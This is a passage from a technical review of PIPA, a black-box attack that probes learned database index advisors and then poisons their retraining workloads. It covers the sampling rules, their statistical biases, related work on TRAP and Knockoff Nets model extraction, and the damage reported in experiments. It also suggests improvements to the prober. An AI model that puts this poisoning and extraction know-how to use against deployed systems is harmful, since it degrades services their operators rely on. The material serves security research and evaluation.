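PIPA checks the costs of its poisoning queries but not of its probing queries, which go straight from IABART into the workload. If an index on the target column would not help a probing query, a good advisor won't recommend it, and the prober records this as a low preference for the column. The prober may instead record a preference for the column that the query needs indexed.

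Suppose an advisor favours columns A and B equally, and each earns a credit of 0.10 in any round with a query that needs it. If the generator writes such a query in 90% of rounds for A but 50% for B, their scores will be about 0.09 and 0.05. More rounds won't close the gap. Dividing by the number of rounds in which the prober targeted each column doesn't help either, since a failed query still counts as a round in which the advisor did not choose the column.

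If the generator missed equally often for every column, all the scores would shrink together and keep the same order. Zheng and colleagues report only an average over random sets of columns, so it is unclear how uneven the misses are. Uneven misses could easily matter on TPC-H, where a typical column gets only about one chance per round. PIPA targets columns with little credit more often, which gives a column missed by chance more tries but also uses queries on columns that IABART cannot hit.

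The prober could catch most misses with "what-if" estimates on its own data. For each query, it would compare the estimated cost without indexes, with each of the four target indexes alone, and with all four together. That makes six estimates per query, or 2,160 for a full run on TPC-H, and the prober could replace any query that failed. The estimates can be wrong, though. Inaccurate cost estimates had misled Microsoft's advisor on most of the queries where GPT-5 clearly beat it. For doubtful queries, the prober would have to build the indexes and measure the actual times.

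### The dependence on SWIRL

SWIRL chose the indexes in IABART's training data, and its choices also determined the test score, so an index accuracy of 0.73 measures agreement with SWIRL. PIPA defines the goal as a query for which the requested indexes are the best ones, and the score is only indirect evidence of that. If SWIRL tends to overlook some kind of column, IABART will learn the same tendency, and the test will not reveal it. In one of the PIPA experiments, for example, SWIRL's masking ruled out the customer's telephone number as an index. If it did the same during labelling, IABART's training data contained no query paired with that column.

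The comparison with GPT-4 and the templates is also somewhat unfair, because only IABART had trained on SWIRL's choices. The test may also be too strict on all of them. When two sets of indexes save almost the same amount, SWIRL picks one, and a query aimed at the other counts as a miss even though an index on its target would work about as well. Comparing costs directly would avoid both problems.

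SWIRL is also one of the four advisors that PIPA probes. PIPA's query generator learned from SWIRL's answers, so its queries may be better aimed at SWIRL than at DQN, DRLindex or DBAbandit. The results for those three are therefore better evidence that the method works on an unfamiliar advisor. Training a second generator on labels from a heuristic advisor, and checking whether the rankings changed, would show how much the generator's dependence on SWIRL matters.

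### Changing existing queries instead

TRAP starts from users' existing queries and changes a few words, by default no more than five. Its strictest setting lets it change only values, such as the kind of film in a search of a film database. A looser setting lets it rearrange the columns already in the query, and the loosest also lets it add columns and conditions from the same tables. Zhou and colleagues argue that nobody may ever run queries written from scratch, and that a learned advisor will inevitably do worse on queries unlike those it trained on. A failure on a slightly altered query is harder to blame on unfamiliar input. Outlier detectors classed 97–99% of TRAP's effective queries as normal.

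TRAP learns its changes by reinforcement, with a reward based on how far the advisor's performance falls. If u(W) is the share of cost that the advisor saves on the original workload W, and u(W′) its share on the altered one, the measure is

1 − u(W′)/u(W).

Across ten advisors, the average loss was 0.49 on TPC-H, 0.39 on TPC-DS and 0.52 on a bank's transactions. This average mixes two kinds of loss, because Zhou and colleagues measured the savings of heuristic advisors against having no indexes, and those of learned advisors against a heuristic advisor's choice. Six of the ten advisors were heuristic. Poisoning cannot affect these, but TRAP can, because it changes the workload rather than the advisor.

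TRAP has some drawbacks for a preference prober. It finds workloads on which an advisor fails rather than ranking the columns, and it cannot reach a column in a table that none of the original queries use. It also trains separately against each advisor, using about 4,000 workloads over 100 passes, whereas PIPA trains IABART once and then probes for 20 rounds. But small edits can help separate two columns that the advisor always recommends together. The prober can take a workload that produces both, remove the conditions on one column, and submit it again. If the advisor drops that column and keeps the other, only the other earns credit in that round.

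## Choosing the next query

The generator can target any column, so the prober has to choose which ones to target. On TPC-H, PIPA's budget allows 1,440 targets at four per query, or about 24 per column. PIPA gives every column the same chance of being chosen in the first round, then adjusts the sampling probabilities according to the credit each column has accumulated.

### PIPA's sampling rule

Zheng and colleagues explain the aim using an imaginary shop database with columns for order number, user number and product number. Suppose the advisor's answers so far rank the columns in that sequence. Another query that suits the order number would probably confirm its lead, and the prober would learn little. A query that suits the product number will probably lead the advisor to recommend that column, which then gains credit and may overtake another. The prober should therefore choose queries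 whose answers could change the ranking, which in PIPA means targeting low-ranked columns.

The advisor will never recommend some low-ranked columns, though, because they hold only a few distinct values and an index on them would barely narrow a search. Their credit stays at zero, so a rule that simply favoured low scores would query them repeatedly. PIPA's rule has an extra term that should prevent this.

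Write μ_p(j) for the chance of column j in round p, and R_p(j) for its average credit over the rounds before p. In the first round, μ_1(j) = 1/L for each of the L columns. After that, the prober computes

m_p(j) = min( μ_{p−1}(j) − α·R_p(j) − β, 0 )

for every column, and then

μ_p(j) = (1/m_p(j)) / Σ (1/m_p(i)), where the sum runs over all columns i.

The step size α controls how strongly the credits change the chances, and the small constant β should filter out hopeless columns. Zheng and colleagues settled on an α of about 0.1 and a β of one tenth of the starting chance.

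### What the printed formula does

With 61 columns, the starting chance is 1/61, or 0.0164, and β is 1/610, or 0.0016. For a column with an average credit of 0.4 after the first round, the formula gives 0.0164 − 0.04 − 0.0016 = −0.0252. For a column with an average of 0.2, it gives −0.0052. Taking the reciprocals of these numbers and dividing each by their sum makes both chances positive. The second column's chance is about 4.8 times the first's, so the rule works as intended in this case.

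A column with no credit gets 0.0164 − 0.0016 = 0.0148. The minimum turns this into 0, and 1/0 is undefined. Zheng and colleagues write that the minimum is meant to force the chance of such a column to 0, so presumably the column drops out. But the advisor recommends at most four columns per round, so at least 57 of the 61 would drop out after round 1. These would include the product number in the shop example, which is the kind of column the prober should ask about next.

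Columns with modest credit would also drop out, because a column needs an average credit of more than 0.1475 to get below zero. The two indexes in PIPA's opening example would have about 0.125 each, so both would drop out. Zheng and colleagues rescale the credits to between 0 and 1 before applying the rule, which may raise them enough, but they do not give the scale.

The exclusion would not last, either. Suppose that four columns each earn 0.4 in round 1 and the other 57 earn nothing. In round 2 the four share all the probability, with 0.25 each. If they earn 0.4 again, the formula gives them 0.25 − 0.04 − 0.0016 = 0.208, which the minimum turns into 0, so they drop out. Each of the other 57 stood at 0 and gets −0.0016, so they all come back with equal chances in round 3. If none of them earns more than 0.4 in that round, the first four get all the probability again in round 4, and the prober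 would spend every second round on the columns it already knows best.

A column is excluded when μ − αR is greater than β, so a larger β excludes fewer columns. In the experiments, however, a larger β shortened the probing and made the ranking less accurate, as one would expect if it excluded more columns.

The rule is evidently meant to sample columns with lower values more often. *Learning-based Index Advisor Poisoning Attack* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier form of the method, and in its diagram columns with values of 8.9, 5.32 and 2.77 have sampling chances of 2%, 6% and 24%. The documentation of the released code, XMUDM's *PIPA*, does not settle the details, so the printed rule still needs interpretation. It refers readers to the paper for how the components work, and its list of settings includes neither α nor β.

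One workable reading is to sample each column in proportion to 1/(β + αR), and to drop a column only after a set number of well-aimed queries have given it no credit. With the same α and β, the weights would be 610 for a column without credit, 46 for an average of 0.2 and 24 for an average of 0.4. This still favors low-ranked columns, but tests each one adequately before dropping it.

Zheng and colleagues did not compare their rule with giving each query an equal chance in every round, so their results can show that probing helps, but not whether this way of choosing queries does.

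### Rules from the bandit literature

Researchers have developed many sampling rules for multi-armed bandits, and most favour the options that look best, which is the reverse of PIPA's rule. To see how they differ, suppose that column A has an average reward of 0.4 after ten tries, column B has 0.2 after ten, and column C has 0.1 after only two. Column j's average reward is denoted m_j, and its number of tries n_j.

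The crudest rule is ε-greedy. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) gives a version that chooses the column with the highest average with probability 1 − ε and each of the others with probability ε/(L − 1), where L is the number of columns. If A has the highest average and ε = 0.1, A gets 90% of the tries and B and C get 5% each, even though B looks twice as good as C and the prober has hardly tried C.

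Softmax grades the chances by the averages:

P(j) = exp(m_j/τ) / Σ exp(m_i/τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly the rule favours the leader. With τ = 0.1, the rule has an 84% chance of choosing A, 11% of choosing B and 4% of choosing C. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) arrives at the same formula by adding random Gumbel noise to each average and choosing the highest total.

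Upper confidence bounds add a bonus for uncertainty. A simple version chooses the column with the highest value of

m_j + √(2·log(1/δ)/n_j),

where a smaller δ means a larger bonus. With δ = 0.1, the values are 1.08 for A, 0.88 for B and 1.62 for C, so the rule chooses C because two tries say so little about it.

Thompson sampling handles uncertainty by chance. It draws a plausible value for each column's true average and chooses the column with the highest draw. If the rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the prober has no prior information, each draw is

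m_j + (σ/√n_j)·Z_j,

where the Z_j are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.2, A wins about 96% of the time, C about 3% and B about 1%. C is ahead of B despite its lower average because its draws vary more.

Exp3, which Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, allows for rewards that change arbitrarily from round to round. It keeps a weight w_j for every column and chooses with probability

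P(j) = (1 − γ)·w_j / Σ w_i + γ/L.

After a reward r between 0 and 1, Exp3 multiplies the chosen column's weight by exp(γ·r / (L·P(j))). Dividing by P(j) compensates for rare choices, so a reward of 0.1 from a column that had a 5% chance of being chosen counts as 2. It might suit a prober whose target changes during probing, for instance because the operator retrains the advisor.

Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling directly account for how many times an option has been tried. PIPA's formula does not include this count, so it treats a column that yielded nothing the one time it was targeted the same as one that yielded nothing all fifty times.

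### Finding the order instead of collecting reward

The bandit rules above are good at keeping regret low. Their users want the rewards, so they reasonably keep choosing the best option long after they have identified it. A prober only needs the right order at the end, so those extra tries are a waste. Bandit researchers call this kind of task pure exploration. In best-arm identification the player must name the single best option, and in top-k identification the best k, either with as few tries as possible or with the lowest chance of error for a fixed number of tries.

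Shin and colleagues describe lil'UCB, a well-known method for finding the best option. It chooses which option to try by an upper confidence bound, stops once one option has had far more tries than all the others together, and names that option as the best. For finding the top k options, Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues proposed LUCB in 2012. In each round, the player splits the options into the k with the highest averages and the rest. The player then tries the option in the top group with the lowest lower confidence bound and the option outside it with the highest upper confidence bound, because these two are the most likely to be in the wrong group. The player stops when the two bounds overlap by no more than a chosen tolerance.

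PIPA's attack needs something very close to this. To separate out the middle group on TPC-H, the prober has to know which columns belong in the top four and which in the top fifteen or so, so most of the later queries should go to columns near those two cutoffs. PIPA's preference for the bottom of the ranking is sensible at the start, when a low score may only mean that a column has not been tested enough. Later, this preference directs queries too far down the ranking. It also gives the fewest queries to the top, where a mistake does the most damage.

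No rule can sort out near-ties on this budget. If the credit from a single try has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of n tries each has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). For a true gap of Δ to be twice that size, each column needs

n = 8σ²/Δ²

tries. With σ = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 takes 8 tries per column and a gap of 0.05 takes 32, which is more than the 20 rounds allow. Methods like LUCB save tries by not spending them where the gap is wide. Their guarantees do not carry over to index advisors in full, though, since the prober only picks the target and the advisor decides which columns earn credit.

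### Adaptive queries in Knockoff Nets

The clearest measurements of how much adaptive querying helps come from model extraction. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) copied image classifiers using only black-box access. They trained four target classifiers, one each for 256 kinds of object, 200 bird species, 67 kinds of indoor scene and five grades of diabetic eye disease. The attacker sends images, receives a probability for each class, and trains a copy (the "knockoff") on the answers. It does not know the target's training data or architecture, or even what the classes mean.

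The attacker takes its images from a large collection in which every image has a label, such as "sparrow". The labels form a tree that runs from broad groups to narrow ones. To choose a query, the attacker starts at the root and picks a branch at random at each level until it reaches a label, and then sends a sample of images with that label. Each branch z has a score H(z), and the chance of taking it is a softmax over the branches at that point:

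π(z) = exp(H(z)) / Σ exp(H(z′)).

After the answers come back, the attacker works out a reward r, compares it with the recent average r̄, and updates the scores:

H(z) ← H(z) + a·(r − r̄)·(1 − π(z)) for the branch it took,

H(z′) ← H(z′) − a·(r − r̄)·π(z′) for each of the others.

The step size a is one divided by the number of times the attacker has made that choice. This method is called a gradient bandit because the update follows the gradient of the expected reward. The 2018 version and the version Orekondy and colleagues published in 2019 both print a plus sign in the second line, but differentiating the softmax gives a minus. Suppose three branches have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the attacker takes the third and receives a reward 0.4 above average. With a step size of 1, the update changes the chances to 0.43, 0.28 and 0.29.

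The reward can have up to three parts, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

- Certainty is the gap between the two highest class probabilities in the answer. A confident answer suggests that the image resembles the target's training data.
- Diversity is Σ max(0, y_k − ȳ_k), where y_k is the probability of class k in the new answer and ȳ_k is its recent average. It keeps the attacker from sending images of the same class over and over.
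- Loss is the cross-entropy between the target's answer and the knockoff's prediction, which is high for images that the knockoff still gets wrong.

Orekondy and colleagues compared this strategy with random choice on three image collections. One pooled 2.2 million images and included the training images of all four targets. The others were the 1.2 million images of the ImageNet challenge and 550,000 images from OpenImages, and any overlap between these two collections and the targets' classes was coincidental. The table gives the percentage accuracy on each target's own test images after 60,000 queries, first for random choice and then for adaptive choice.

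| Target | Target's own accuracy | Pooled collection | ImageNet | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 78.8 | 76.6 / 82.7 | 75.4 / 76.2 | 73.6 / 74.2 |
| Birds | 76.5 | 68.3 / 74.7 | 68.0 / 69.7 | 65.6 / 70.1 |
| Indoor scenes | 74.9 | 68.3 / 76.3 | 66.5 / 69.9 | 69.9 / 70.2 |
| Eye disease | 58.1 | 48.9 / 48.3 | 47.7 / 44.6 | 47.0 / 47.7 |

In the pooled collection, adaptive choice added 6 to 8 points for three of the targets. For the birds, it reached 68.3% with about 10,000 queries, while random choice took 60,000. In the other two collections the gains were mostly small. The paper's table shows two losses, both for eye disease, although its text describes the improvement as consistent across all targets. The eye-disease classifier gave confident answers to every image, so the attacker learned little from the certainty reward.

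Which reward worked best also depended on the collection. When it contained the training images, certainty alone did best, and adding the other two rewards made the results slightly worse because they encouraged unnecessary exploration. Rewarding uncertainty did worse than rewarding certainty because the uncertain images were mostly irrelevant, although it is a popular choice in active learning, where a learner selects examples for a person to label. In ImageNet and OpenImages no reward helped much, and the largest gain came from combining all three on the birds.

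The final sampling probabilities also reflected the target's classes. With the pooled collection, the labels the attacker came to favour matched those classes. With the other collections, an attacker copying the bird classifier drew mainly on images of birds and other animals. A preference prober could read its own sampler in the same way. If the sampler favours rewarded options, its probabilities give a rough preference ranking. In PIPA the ranking is roughly reversed, because a high probability marks a column with little credit.

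The strategy requires images with useful labels. When Orekondy and colleagues copied a commercial face-analysis service, for about $30 worth of queries, they had no such labels and chose the images at random. An index prober is better off because the schema gives it a complete list of columns to target.

### How the sampler changes the scores

Unequal chances can distort the ranking they are supposed to improve, partly because PIPA's score K also counts the rounds in which no query targeted the column. Suppose the advisor recommends a column only when the prober targets it, and that column A then earns 0.4 and column B 0.2. With equal chances, each column is a target in about 70% of the rounds on TPC-H, so the scores average 0.28 and 0.14. If the rule then cuts A's chance to 1/4.8 of B's and leaves B's unchanged, A is a target in only about 22% of the rounds from then on and averages 0.09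 over those later rounds. If this continues long enough, A's score falls below B's. The rule then raises A's chance again, so the two scores tend to drift toward each other instead of settling in the right order.

The revised score K_T removes this problem by counting only the rounds that targeted the column. A subtler problem remains because the results determine how often the prober tries each column.

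Take a column whose credit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that its true average is 0.5. The prober tries it once, and tries it again only if the result was 0. Half the time it gets a 1 straight away and stops with an average of 1. Otherwise the second try brings a 0 or a 1, and the average ends up at 0 or 0.5. The expected average is

½·1 + ¼·0 + ¼·0.5 = 0.625.

If the prober tries again only after a 1, the expected average is 0.375. Each single result is fair in both cases, but the average is biased because only one kind of first result is averaged with a second.

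Nie and colleagues proved that the downward error is very common. The first condition of their theorem, Exploit, requires that if the sampler would choose an option with a certain average, it would also choose it with a higher average from the same number of tries, with everything else unchanged. The second, independence of irrelevant options, requires that when the sampler passes over an option, that option's results do not affect which of the others it chooses. If both hold, the expected average of every option after a fixed number of rounds is at most its true average. The two are equal only if an option's results do not affect how often the sampler tries it. With only two options, Exploit is enough. ε-greedy, lil'UCB and common forms of Thompson sampling meet both conditions.

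The reason is the same as in the example with zeros and ones. The sampler returns to an option after a lucky start, and further tries pull its average back down, but it stops trying an option after an unlucky start, so that average stays low. In simulations with 8 to 40 rounds, true averages between 0.25 and 1, and rewards with a standard deviation of 1, Nie and colleagues found errors of −0.25 to −0.37.

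If all the averages were off by the same amount, the ranking would survive, but the errors differ between options. Nie and colleagues work out a case with two options that pay 0 or 1. The player tries each once, and then tries the better one again, or option 1 if they are tied. With true averages of μ1 and μ2, the errors are

−½·μ1·(1 − μ1)·μ2 for option 1, and −½·μ2·(1 − μ2)·(1 − μ1) for option 2.

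If the true averages are 0.80 and 0.78, the expected averages come out at about 0.74 and 0.76, in the wrong order.

The theorem doesn't cover a sampler that avoids high scorers, as PIPA's should, because such a sampler becomes less likely to choose a column as that column's average rises, which violates Exploit. But the theorem still gives the direction of the error for an idealised version that always tries the column with the lowest average. If the sign of every reward is reversed, this sampler always picks the column with the highest average, so it meets both conditions. It therefore underestimates the reversed rewards and so overestimates the real ones, as in the example where the prober tried again only after a 0.

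Shin and colleagues cover both directions. If N is the number of times the prober tries an option, and its expected value is finite and above zero, then

error of the average = −Cov(average, N) / E[N].

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive if averages tend to be higher when there are more tries. When the prober tries again only after a 0, the covariance is −0.1875 and the expected number of tries is 1.5, which gives the error of 0.125 found above.

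Their main theorem gives the direction of the error when the analyst may also use the data to decide when to stop and which option to study. It assumes that every option the analyst might study has a finite true average, at least one try and a finite expected number of tries. The theorem uses a quantity that equals 1/N, where N is the option's number of tries, if the analyst ends up studying the option, and 0 if not. If raising any one of the option's results never increases this quantity, the expected average is too low or exactly right. If raising a result never decreases it, the expected average is too high or exactly right. Avoiding high scorers therefore makes the expected average too high or exactly right when the number of rounds is fixed and the column is picked in advance.

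Stopping at a good moment also pushes averages up. If a prober keeps trying a column that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability and stops at the first 1, the expected average is about 0.69 instead of 0.5. PIPA's main experiments avoid this by fixing the number of rounds at 20, but a prober who stops when a clear favourite appears will overestimate its lead. Looking only at the winner has a similar effect. Among 61 equally good columns with normally distributed errors, the highest average is expected to be about 2.3 standard errors above the true value. Shin and colleagues prove that for lil'UCB these upward effects always outweigh the downward effect of its sampling, so its reported winner looks better on average than it is.

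These theorems are only a rough guide to PIPA. They assume that each try is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, whereas the credits within a round come from one shared workload. The printed rule also excludes columns without credit, so it combines avoiding high scorers with abandoning the lowest ones.

The error shrinks as tries accumulate, provided that every column keeps being tried. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, show that the average converges to the truth if the number of tries grows without limit, but that it is not enough for the expected number to do so. Their counterexample is a sampler that tries option 1 once and never tries it again if the result is extreme enough to occur only 5% of the time. The expected number of tries still grows without limit, but in one run out of twenty the extreme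 result remains the final average. A prober that permanently drops a column after one bad round takes the same risk.

### Correcting for unequal chances

The prober sets the sampling probabilities itself, so it can use them to correct the averages. If q_p is the chance that round p targets a given column and r_p is the credit the column earns in that round, the corrected average is

(1/P) · Σ r_p / q_p, summed over the rounds in which the prober targeted the column.

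A column with a one-in-four chance of getting a turn thus counts four times when it gets one, which on average makes up for the rounds when it doesn't. The result is unbiased even if q_p depends on earlier answers. For PIPA, q_p is the chance that at least one of the round's queries targets the column. If a single query targets it with probability s, then q_p = 1 − (1 − s)^18 on TPC-H. In the example with A and B, the correction brings the expected scores back to 0.4 and 0.2.

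The correction fails if a column's chance of being chosen is ever zero, because dividing by zero is impossible and later rounds cannot make up for the missing tries. A prober who uses it should therefore give every column a minimum chance above zero, as Exp3 does with γ/L.

The correction increases variance. Suppose a column earns exactly 0.2 every time the prober targets it, with no noise. If the chance of targeting it is 5%, each round contributes 0.2/0.05 = 4 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The average over 20 rounds is correct in expectation but has a standard deviation of 0.195, almost as large as the true value. If the chance is 70%, the standard deviation falls to 0.03. In Nie and colleagues' experiments with ε-greedy, the correction removed the bias but raised the mean squared error to between 244% and 399% of the plain average's.

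They also tried two alternatives. One is to take two results at every step, use only the first to decide what to try next, and compute the average only from the second. This is unbiased too, but it leaves half the data out of the average, and the mean squared error for ε-greedy was 123–135% of the plain average's. The other is to estimate the true averages by maximum likelihood, accounting for how likely the sampler was to make its choices. For ε-greedy this left less than 10% of the bias and cut the mean squared error to 52–94% of the plain average's. It requires full knowledge of the sampling rule and some added randomness in the choices. A prober can easily arrange both, though an outside analyst usually lacks them. The prober would also have to assume a form for the distribution of the credits.

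Strongly unequal chances are probably not worthwhile with PIPA's budget. Equal chances already make each column a target in most rounds, even on TPC-DS, where the share is about 57%, and they introduce no bias of this kind. A reasonable compromise would be to use equal chances in the early rounds, then focus the later rounds on columns near the two lines that matter to the attack, while giving every other column a minimum chance.

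## How well probing worked against four index advisors

Zheng and colleagues tested their rankings indirectly, by using each one to poison the advisor it described and treating the damage as a sign of how much the probing had revealed. The attack did harm in every setting of the main experiments, usually more than when the columns were chosen at random. How much of this success came from the advisor's answers is less clear, because a prober could have guessed part of the ranking without them.

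### The experiments

The tests covered DQN, DRLindex, DBAbandit and SWIRL on the TPC-H and TPC-DS benchmarks, each with 1 GB and 10 GB of data. SWIRL needs no trials. The other three advisors are trial-based, and each came in two variants. The "b" variant keeps the parameters from its best trial and recommends the best set of indexes it found. The "m" variant averages the parameters over its last 100 trials (10 for DBAbandit), and its score is the average performance of those trials. Counting variants separately, there were seven advisors and 28 combinations of advisor and database. Each advisor could recommend at most four indexes, the prober had 20 rounds, and Zheng and colleagues ran each experiment ten times.

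The researchers started each run by building a normal workload from the benchmark's query templates, giving each template a random frequency. They trained the advisor on this workload, probed it, and wrote a set of hostile queries based on the ranking. Then they retrained the advisor on the normal and hostile queries together and measured how well its new recommendations served the normal workload. The two sets were the same size, so half of the retraining queries were hostile, compared with 1% in the paper's opening example.

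The ranking determines which columns the hostile queries target. For each query, the prober picks four columns at random from the middle group, and IABART writes a query that should benefit from indexes on them. The prober keeps the query if running it on the prober's own data takes less work with those four indexes than with an index on the top-ranked column. This check is fairly weak because it compares four indexes with one, so a query can pass even if an index on the top column would help it a lot.

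### Measuring the damage

The main measure is absolute degradation, or AD. Write c_before for the cost of the normal workload with the indexes that the advisor recommended before the poisoning, c_after for its cost with the indexes recommended afterwards, and c_none for its cost without indexes. Then

AD = (c_after − c_before) / (c_none − c_before).

In the opening example, the cost was 917,628 before the attack, 1,101,153 after it and 1,224,504 without indexes, so

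AD = (1,101,153 − 917,628) / (1,224,504 − 917,628) = 183,525 / 306,876 ≈ 0.60.

The attack raised the cost by only 20%, but that erased about 60% of the 306,876 that the indexes had saved. An AD of 0 means no damage, and an AD of 1 means that the workload runs as slowly as it would without indexes. An AD above 1 means that the new indexes make the workload slower than it would be with no indexes. A negative AD means that the extra queries improved the advisor. Heuristic advisors always score 0.

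Because AD is the share of the advisor's reward that the attack removes, a small loss can produce a large AD when the original reward is small. An advisor whose savings fall from 2% to 1% has an AD of 0.5, although its users would hardly notice.

Relative degradation, or RD, is PIPA's AD minus the AD that random extra queries cause. It corrects for the fact that any unfamiliar training data can disturb an advisor. Zheng and colleagues report these averages:

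| Database | SWIRL | DQN-b | DQN-m | DBAbandit-b | DBAbandit-m | DRLindex-b | DRLindex-m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPC-H, 1 GB | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| TPC-H, 10 GB | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| TPC-DS, 1 GB | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| TPC-DS, 10 GB | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

PIPA did more damage than random queries in all 28 cases, by 0.40 on average, but the margin varied widely. Relative to random queries, DBAbandit lost nearly all its benefit on the larger TPC-H database and very little on the larger TPC-DS one. DRLindex was generally the most vulnerable. Zheng and colleagues suspect this is because its description of the workload is sparse and its reward reacts strongly to small changes in cost. The implementation may also have contributed. DRLindex had no public code, so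 Lu and colleagues, who describe the earlier form of the attack, wrote their own version, and the PIPA tests presumably used it too.

### Smaller doses of poison

A real attacker would rarely control half of the training data. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran a separate test with 180 hostile queries and normal workloads of different sizes, with ratios of hostile to normal queries from 1:100 to 100:1. PIPA harmed every advisor, even at 1:100.

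The largest average AD at 1:100 was 0.32, for DQN-m. The opening example also involves a DQN advisor and 1% hostile queries, but its AD of 0.60 is almost twice as high, so it seems to be an unusually bad case. DQN-m's RD was also 0.32, so random queries did practically no damage on average. SWIRL's RD was only 0.04.

This test also casts some doubt on the exact figures in the main results. Its results on TPC-H at 10 GB with equal numbers of hostile and normal queries should roughly match those of the main experiment. But DBAbandit's two variants had RDs of 0.18 and 0.30, compared with 0.94 for both in the main experiment, and the average over all seven advisors was 0.24 instead of 0.55. This test used larger workloads and five runs instead of ten. Either workload size has a large effect, or the results vary considerably between sets of runs.

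### What the ranking added

To find out where the damage came from, Zheng and colleagues compared PIPA with five other ways of producing the extra queries:

- filling in the benchmark's own templates, with random frequencies
- writing random valid queries with the finite state machine
- having IABART write queries for randomly chosen columns
- having IABART write queries for columns in the bottom half of the estimated ranking
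- having IABART write queries for the middle columns of a ranking based on the advisor's actual parameters

PIPA's average AD was 0.2 to 0.6 higher than that of the first two methods, which don't use IABART. The comparison with random columns is better evidence about probing because both methods use the same generator and differ only in the choice of columns. PIPA's lead over both random and low-ranked columns was 0.05 to 0.4, depending on the advisor and database. So the generator probably accounts for a good part of the attack's strength, and the ranking sometimes added little.

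The ranking made the attack more reliable. Only PIPA and the version with the true parameters had a positive AD throughout. Random columns and benchmark templates sometimes improved SWIRL's performance, by up to 40% on the smaller TPC-H database. SWIRL normally trains on varied workloads, so the extra variety may have helped it.

The paper's text overstates PIPA's lead over attacks that use random columns. It describes PIPA as always significantly better, but also reports that random and low-ranked columns sometimes did comparable damage on TPC-DS, for example to DQN-m at 1 GB. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to TPC-DS having many more candidate columns, among which some advisors choose less well. Once an attack knocks out one critical index, it matters little how the attacker chose the target. Against DRLindex-b on the same database, three of the six methods reached an AD of 0.96, so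 at least one method other than PIPA and the true-parameter version did just as well.

DQN-m also shows that RD is a poor measure of what probing contributes. If random columns did about as much damage as PIPA, the difference between them was close to zero, yet the table lists an RD of 0.39. The random queries behind that figure must therefore have come at least partly from the weaker methods without IABART, though the paper does not specify which ones.

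### The ranking against the true parameters

The version with the true parameters shows what an attacker could do if they could see the advisor's internals, and Zheng and colleagues call it near-optimal. PIPA, which needs only black-box access, did about as much damage overall. They conclude that its estimated ranking works as well for this purpose as the real parameters.

PIPA even did better against DQN than an attack that used the true parameters. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to DQN's sparse parameters, which gave weight to only four of TPC-H's columns.

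This explanation is plausible, but it makes the win less impressive, because the attacker with the true parameters was choosing the middle group almost arbitrarily from 57 tied columns. The comparisons with the other advisors are more informative, though the paper doesn't explain how it turned a neural network's parameters into a single ranking of columns.

### Why the middle columns did the most damage

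Targeting middle-ranked columns did clearly more damage in most cases than targeting low-ranked ones, partly because some advisors filter out unsuitable columns before choosing. When Zheng and colleagues aimed hostile queries at three low-ranked columns, DQN and SWIRL had already excluded two of them, so only the queries aimed at the third, the customer number in the customer table, did any damage.

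The other reason is that a mediocre index can stop an advisor from searching for a better one, which a useless index would not do. After the attack with middle-ranked columns, DQN's reward settled at around 10, which was high enough to end its search. After the attack with low-ranked columns, the reward was between 0 and 5, so DQN kept exploring and found the best index, on the part number in the order lines, after 320 trials. DBAbandit behaved similarly. It kept two mediocre indexes that gave a reward of about 9, but when the reward fell to zero, it replaced its choices and found the best index again.

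The pattern was similar for SWIRL, although it does not search at this stage. In one TPC-H example, its indexes saved 20.48% of the cost before poisoning, 15.89% after the attack with low-ranked columns and 9.34% after the attack with middle-ranked ones. The two attacks had ADs of 0.22 and 0.54, respectively.

Zheng and colleagues chose the limits of the middle group by experimenting with DQN on TPC-H at 10 GB. They first used a group of only four columns and moved it down the ranking. The damage was greatest when the group began in fifth place. The columns ranked first, second and fourth were all part numbers, from three different tables. Queries that join on the part number would presumably have strengthened the index that the attack was meant to weaken.

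They then varied the lower end of the group. Stopping a quarter of the way down the ranking gave the highest average damage and the least variation. Extending the group to seven-eighths of the way down cut the average AD to about 0.1. This is good evidence that the ranking contained real information. If the scores had been mostly noise, mid-ranked columns would have been no better as targets than lower-ranked ones, and moving the limit would have changed little.

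The main experiments then used these limits on cases that included DQN on the same database, so the results for that case probably look somewhat better than they should. The other advisors and databases are a fairer test because they were not used to set the limits.

### How many rounds it took

Zheng and colleagues varied the number of probing rounds from 0 to 20 for DQN and SWIRL, using the larger TPC-H database and the smaller TPC-DS one. On TPC-H, the damage to DQN was greatest after four rounds, and two rounds were enough to do satisfactory damage to SWIRL. On TPC-DS, the attack needed up to 15 rounds. Probing was quick, taking about a minute per round for DQN on TPC-H.

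Damage generally rose with the number of rounds, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to a more accurate ranking. But the ranking must still have been very incomplete when the attack on SWIRL began to work, because two rounds with four recommendations each can give credit to at most eight columns. The middle group on TPC-H runs from fifth to about fifteenth place, so at least seven of its eleven places went to columns with no credit. The exact order within this group cannot have mattered much. Identifying the few columns at the top and avoiding them may have been enough.

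DQN seems to have needed more than that. Avoiding the top four columns did little damage when the group extended far down the list, so the attacker also had to leave out the weak columns. At most 16 columns can receive credit in four rounds, just enough to fill the first fifteen places. The advisor probably repeated some of its recommendations, in which case part of the group was still arbitrary.

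The settings of the sampling rule mattered less. Zheng and colleagues tried values of α from 0.01 to 10, and larger values made the damage vary more from run to run. For β, they measured speed and accuracy instead of damage. They measured speed by counting the rounds until the members of the top, middle and low groups stayed the same for three rounds, and this number fell as β rose.

### No comparison with a true order

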